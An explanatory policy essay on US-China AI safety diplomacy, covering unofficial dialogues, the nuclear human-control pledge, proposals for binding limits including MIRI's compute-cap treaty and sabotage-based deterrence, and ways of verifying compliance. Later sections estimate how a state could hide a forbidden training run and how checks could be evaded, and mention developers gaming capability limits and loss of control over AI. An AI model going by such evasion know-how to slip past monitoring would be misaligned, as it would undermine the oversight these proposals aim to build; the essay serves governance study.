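The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. They held the eighth round in Beijing in late October 2025, the same week that Trump met Xi in Busan. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the eight Americans, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the 16 Chinese participants.

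They produced a joint text, National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). Its recommendations on AI include:

- a promise by both countries not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
- official talks on AI safety that focus on compatible ways of testing models
- joint work at the UN on red lines, with other countries such as Britain and Singapore joining discussions of extreme risks
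- a separate dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts

The agreement treats compatible testing as a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. This fits what Bessent said a year later about exchanging best practices, but the idea was already common among experts.

The same text recommends that both governments allow more trade in chips that don't threaten national security. Several participants had a business interest in this trade, including the head of a semiconductor association's secretariat in the Chinese delegation and an executive from a technology trade group in the American one. Neither delegation's list includes anyone from a company that builds frontier models, although the participants wanted such companies to discuss loss of control.

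### Where the nuclear pledge came from

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of talks with Tsinghua laid "the groundwork" for Biden and Xi's pledge in Lima in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. But the idea predates any agreement on it that the teams have published. Fu and Allen's December 2020 list of points of agreement mentioned human oversight of AI weapons in general but included no separate commitment on nuclear weapons.

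In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that Washington declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The Pentagon made this commitment in 2022. In November 2023, experts described human control of nuclear weapons as an ideal subject for the new official talks, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended it as an early success in January 2024, and in April the organisers reported that both teams agreed on it. In May, an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment (The Japan Times, 2024).

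The teams may have discussed the idea in private much earlier, since Schneider says that even the first scenarios included nuclear weapons. Still, the dialogue more likely contributed by making Chinese officials comfortable with an American request. The view that the organisers reported in April 2024 concerned the "final decision" to use nuclear weapons, which is closer to the Lima sentence than to the Pentagon's broader promise. This resemblance is only weak evidence of the dialogue's influence, because the commission's version was narrow too.

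Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, gives a different account. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he says the sentence took more than a year of negotiation, partly because China distrusts American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar language. He calls unofficial talks valuable but says they can't replace official ones. Sullivan has his own reasons to credit the government, but he was better placed than the organisers to know what happened inside it. None of these accounts names anyone who carried the idea from the dialogue into either government.

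### Who first proposed an incident channel

Two years before Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel, scientists at the Venice meeting proposed that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). But they wanted a wider international arrangement that also included registering models, and there is no public evidence that Bessent's team used their proposal.

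Xiao Qian's suggestion was closer in form and time to the American proposal. On 3 September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommended that the two governments designate emergency contact points for AI. Seventeen days later, in New York, the United States proposed an alert line. Xiao's article may have made the proposal easier for Beijing to accept. The two governments may also have been discussing such a line already, with Xiao's knowledge. A well-connected scholar can prepare the public for a decision as well as propose one, so the dates alone don't show who influenced whom.

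### Barriers, suspicion and the organisers' replies

American and Chinese experts now find it harder to meet. The National Committee's participants asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars to get conference visas. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to take part without worrying that it will make later travel harder, and recommends meeting online or in third countries. Either option helps with visas but doesn't protect anyone whose own government disapproves of the contact. At the 2025 Brookings event, Xiao also said that new sanctions make the talks more difficult.

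The same people also keep meeting. Xiao belongs to the Tsinghua team and attended the National Committee's dialogue. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, signed the first three IDAIS statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed two of them, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Familiarity builds trust, which Meserole says developed partly over dinners and private conversations. But the 12 dialogues have overlapping members, so they aren't 12 independent signs of agreement. Scientists who attend a meeting on extreme AI risks are more likely than their colleagues to worry about them. The philosopher Toby Ord found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, according to Silicon UK, but that is weak evidence of what either government would accept.

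Chinese participants' ties to the state are both a weakness and an advantage. China Focus notes that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or the government's message. But a former vice foreign minister like Fu can reach officials whom an independent critic could not. An American who wants to know what Beijing might accept may also find a semi-official answer more useful than a frank private one, provided they don't mistake it for independent advice.

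Some Americans suspect that Beijing uses such contacts to influence them, especially when Chinese money is involved. In 2018 the University of Texas at Austin refused funding from the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), a Hong Kong organisation, after Senator Ted Cruz warned of Chinese propaganda. CUSEF has also supported a dialogue on strategic stability that covers AI and nuclear risk. The suspicion applies less to the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, whose named funders are not Chinese. China Focus argues that Washington should treat the talks as a source of information about Chinese thinking. That information is a good reason to listen to participants, but treating the talks this way would do little to reassure Chinese experts who already worry about the consequences of attending.

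Changes of government are a greater problem for the American side. Kahl served under Biden, whose AI policy Trump reversed, and China Focus says that the Americans in these dialogues move in largely different circles from the security specialists who now shape policy. The National Committee's participants wanted formal links between unofficial and official talks. Track 1.5 meetings, which officials attend, are a partial solution. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society took part in one in Beijing in August 2026. But greater official involvement makes it harder for governments to deny responsibility for what participants say.

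Edelman replies to the sceptics that busy officials can't spend 100 hours in a dialogue or write 50-page studies of every issue, so they rely on outsiders for ideas. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, adds that progress is "very jagged", with unproductive meetings followed by sudden advances. Edelman's argument fits the glossary, which took years of work that neither government had done. Hass may be right too, but if every unproductive meeting counts as preparation for a later advance, no number of failed meetings could show that the talks don't work. The two institutions could offer better evidence if they waited perhaps five years and then published the summary reports they sent to their governments.

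## Proposals for binding limits and how compliance could be checked

The red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024 are not binding. To make them binding, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what to forbid and on how each could tell whether the other was cheating. Four recent proposals take very different approaches to this, and only one includes a full text that governments could sign.

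### Amodei's sequence of small agreements

Dario Amodei's first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, would require little of either government. Both already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that forbids states to make these weapons by any means. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution also obliges every state to stop private groups from making them. The new ban would matter mainly if it specified what governments must require of AI developers, such as testing powerful models for biological misuse before release.

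In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urges the convention's members to use this unexpected opening instead of analysing the details of the proposal. But Trump did not offer to let anyone inspect American AI companies, which Amodei's second step might require.

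Accounts of that second step differ. According to Roytburg, Amodei wants governments to be able to verify each other's commitments. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do. A good test is enough to measure a model that its developer hands over, but checking a commitment also requires finding models that the other government has hidden. The third step, a global alert system, would give every country something like the incident channel between the United States and China.

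The sequence could take more time than Amodei thinks the world has. According to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026), he told the Council that AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within two years. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should also improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

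### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, wants to stop the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier draft with a similar aim, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

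MIRI's treaty measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

This ceiling is lower than the amount of compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

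The treaty also bans anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its top speed, they would reach the monitored threshold in 18 days and the banned threshold in about five years. American export rules are far looser. They allow a foreign data centre to provide Chinese companies with the computing power of about 760 H200s without a licence, which could exceed the banned threshold in 38 days.

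Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that the United States and China would run through an Executive Council, to which they could add other members. Both would have to stop frontier development, restrict research on better training methods and admit inspectors. They would then press other countries to join, using sanctions where necessary, and disrupt forbidden projects if sanctions failed. The proposal seeks to include every country because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

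Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets and that no government currently has the political will. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thinks the chance is one in 10,000 has little reason to sign even a well-drafted agreement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

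*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it.

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory is about to train a model that could give Beijing a decisive military advantage. American hackers could quietly corrupt the training so that the model never works properly. If that failed, they could damage the data centre's power supply, and as a last resort the United States could bomb the building. China could do the same to an American laboratory. If each government expects this response, neither has much reason to start training such a model.

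Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they advocate attacks. They say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to make it stable. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, so governments that took their advice would have to prepare for sabotage. They would also have to leave their own most advanced projects vulnerable and avoid retaliating if attacked.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but raises three problems. An attack could escalate into a war. Deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. And if companies protected their projects well against hacking, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The last problem is already relevant because security measures that protect a model from theft also protect it from sabotage.

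Sabotage would also undermine the incident channel. If an AI system failed, its operator would not know whether it had malfunctioned or a rival had attacked it. If the operator's government reported the failure through the channel, it might be telling the attacker that the sabotage had worked.

### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

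Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also wrote mainly for companies. To make such a limit binding internationally, the United States and China would each have to impose it on its own developers and prove to the other that it had done so.

Their preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example is about 2.3. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and divides it into words, or pieces of words, in the same way.

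OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most other techniques only draw on abilities that a model acquires by learning to predict a huge body of text. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity would be good as one of several measures.

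Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to work together on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit:

- It misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeds.
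- It is easy to game. For example, a developer close to the limit could hold back some of its best material from the first stage and use it in the second.
- It would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, because the limit wouldn't count it.

Kaplan also wants to pace AI development, so these objections concern only the measure used. They would be more serious between governments than between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their scores voluntarily, but Beijing could not check either company's figures without access to an unfinished model, and Washington would have the same problem with Chinese developers.

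### Five ways to check

All four proposals depend on each side knowing what the other's developers are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that governments could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

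A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip from the day it left the factory. If the register placed 20,000 chips in a data centre and inspectors found 14,000, the owner would have to account for the other 6,000. A register would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before it began and chips from factories that don't report. The last gap is large because Chinese manufacturers already supply much of China's market. No international register exists. The closest equivalent is the paperwork that American export rules require, and Beijing objects to those rules.

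Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and see how the operator has connected them. They would notice extra racks, or cables joining several small clusters into one. But they can visit only sites they know about, and a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore give them continuous physical access at first. The United States and China do not inspect each other's AI data centres.

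Satellites already observe large data centres without anyone's permission. Analysts can estimate a data centre's size from its cooling equipment, electrical substation and heat output. A sudden increase in electricity use is another clue, but only if the grid operator shares its data or someone intercepts it. These methods can reveal a huge new site but not what its chips are doing. They are also much less likely to detect chips that a government has spread among ordinary data centres or put underground.

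Records from the chips come closest to showing what an operator has trained. One method would work like this:

1. The operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if the copy changes.
2. The inspectors choose an interval at random.
3. They repeat that part of the training on a computer that both sides trust, starting from the saved copy and using the data the operator says it used.
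4. If the result has the same fingerprint as the next saved copy, the operator's record of that interval was honest.

Repeating the calculation exactly is hard because chips can round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. The method also doesn't cover chips the operator hasn't declared. Two of the monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues examine could help detect undeclared work at a known site. Network taps would record how much data moves between chips, and sensors would measure the site's electricity use so that it could be compared with the work the site reports. Some current chips can produce a signed statement about the software they are running, but an owner with physical access to the chip can try to forge it.

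Whistleblowers could reveal a secret site that instruments had not detected and explain why a government built it. A large training run needs many engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. But each may know only a small part of the project, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners could face prosecution for spying. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but no international programme does the same.

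### How large a hidden training run would be

A secret training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap in MIRI's proposed treaty, would need about 290,000 chips if it lasted 100 days and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would need about 400 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 330,000 American homes use.

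A government could hardly hide a single site of that size from satellites, but it might obtain the chips legally. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the combined H200 allowances of four of the approved Chinese buyers would be enough.

A run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations is much harder to find. It needs only about 290 chips running for 100 days and 400 kilowatts of power, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $9 million. This is why the treaty has to control groups of chips as small as 17, and why satellites can't enforce it.

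Progress in hardware and software also makes large runs easier to hide. The table starts with the 10²⁷ run and adds one change at a time. The rates of improvement are illustrative.

| Situation | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| Newer chips do 2.5 times the work for 1.5 times the power | 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 240 MW |
| Better algorithms also cut the work to a third each year for two years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 27 MW |
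| The developer also takes 300 days instead of 100 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4,300 | 9 MW |

In the last row, a country could train a model as capable as the original one in a single medium-sized data centre. Better algorithms make the largest difference. Epoch AI measures their effect by comparing models' abilities with the computing power used to train them. A treaty with a fixed cap on the number of operations would therefore permit more capable models every year. MIRI proposes restricting research on algorithms as well, but a new training method may be a few pages of mathematics, which no satellite or chip register can detect.

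Reinforcement learning may be harder for inspectors to detect than the first stage of training. In that first stage, thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, so they usually sit close together. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is the model attempting tasks, which a developer can spread across many sites. A chip running these attempts also looks much like one serving customers.

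Reinforcement learning has probably become more important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI abilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, although the timing alone doesn't prove causation. MIRI's cap counts all training operations, including those used for reinforcement learning, but inspectors would need good records from the chips to count them.

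### How likely detection has to be

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a country gains 10 if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses 40 if the other side catches it. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating is worth

10(1 − *d*) − 40*d* = 10 − 50*d*.

This is negative when *d* is above 20%, so a country that expects to get caught more than one time in five does better by complying.

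Several weak checks could together reach this level. If six independent checks each have a 4% chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁶, or about 22%. But the checks may not be independent. A country that ran smuggled chips in a tunnel might evade the register, the inspectors and the chip records at once, leaving three checks with a combined chance of about 12% of catching it.

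The required chance of detection also rises with the gain from cheating. If cheating could produce an AI system that gave one country lasting military superiority, the gain might be 100 instead of 10, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 71%. If the gain is still 10 but the other side punishes only half the violations it discovers, letting the cheating country keep its gain from the rest, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. Beijing and Washington would each have to believe that the other would punish violations it discovered, even during a trade negotiation.

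Inspectors also have to detect a violation before the model is finished. A finished model can fit on a few portable drives, so finding the site afterward could help to punish the violation but not undo it.

### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without them

Arms control offers examples of both strong and weak verification. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each side's inspectors watched. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

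The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile from 2008 onwards, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. This sequence suggests that the inspections helped, but they weren't the only reason for the treaty's early success. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both wanted the agreement, and both countries kept many other nuclear weapons.

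The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not force it to allow an investigation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

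Advanced AI chips resemble missiles in that few factories can make them and inspectors can count them. But unlike a missile, the same chips can serve different purposes, such as training a forbidden model or running a hospital's records system, much as a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. A limit on large groups of chips could therefore borrow from the missile treaty, but a ban on certain research would face most of the problems of the biological weapons treaty.

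### Spying, sovereignty and speed

The American objection of 2001 would come up again in any talks about inspecting AI. An inspector in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models, and one in a Chinese data centre might learn what the army uses models for. Engineers working on nuclear disarmament have tried to solve a similar problem with devices that measure a warhead's radiation but display only "yes" or "no". An AI inspection device could likewise show only whether a training run was below the limit.

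Each side would then suspect that the device had hidden functions. To check, the two governments could build several identical devices together, pick one at random to install and take another apart. Security features inside the chips would be harder to make acceptable. China already fears hidden access in American chips and would see a reporting function designed in California as a form of it. Washington would have the same doubts about one designed by Huawei.

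Since 1997, the United States and China have both accepted international inspectors at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither rejects foreign inspectors on principle. Each accepted this limit because others did too. Binding limits on AI still face the objection that no foreign body should decide what a country's companies may build. Michael Kratsios has made this argument for the United States, and China has never offered to open its laboratories. Both governments also regard AI as more important to their power than chemicals, and even for chemical inspections, an American law lets the president refuse on national security grounds.

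Negotiations may also be too slow. Talks on the missile treaty began six years before the signing, whereas Amodei expects AI to reach the level he worries about within two years. Scher and colleagues reply that governments should have a text ready before a crisis makes them want one. The small Executive Council they propose could also change the thresholds without asking every member. Loosening the thresholds would be easier than tightening them, but as algorithms improve, the council would more often need to lower the cap, and each reduction would outlaw work that companies had been doing legally.

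Some of the work on checking compliance can start before the two governments agree on any limit. Their engineers could try to defeat each other's monitoring devices on an old, publicly available model, so that neither side risks revealing secrets. If they wait until the governments sign a treaty, its limits could apply for years before anyone can check compliance.
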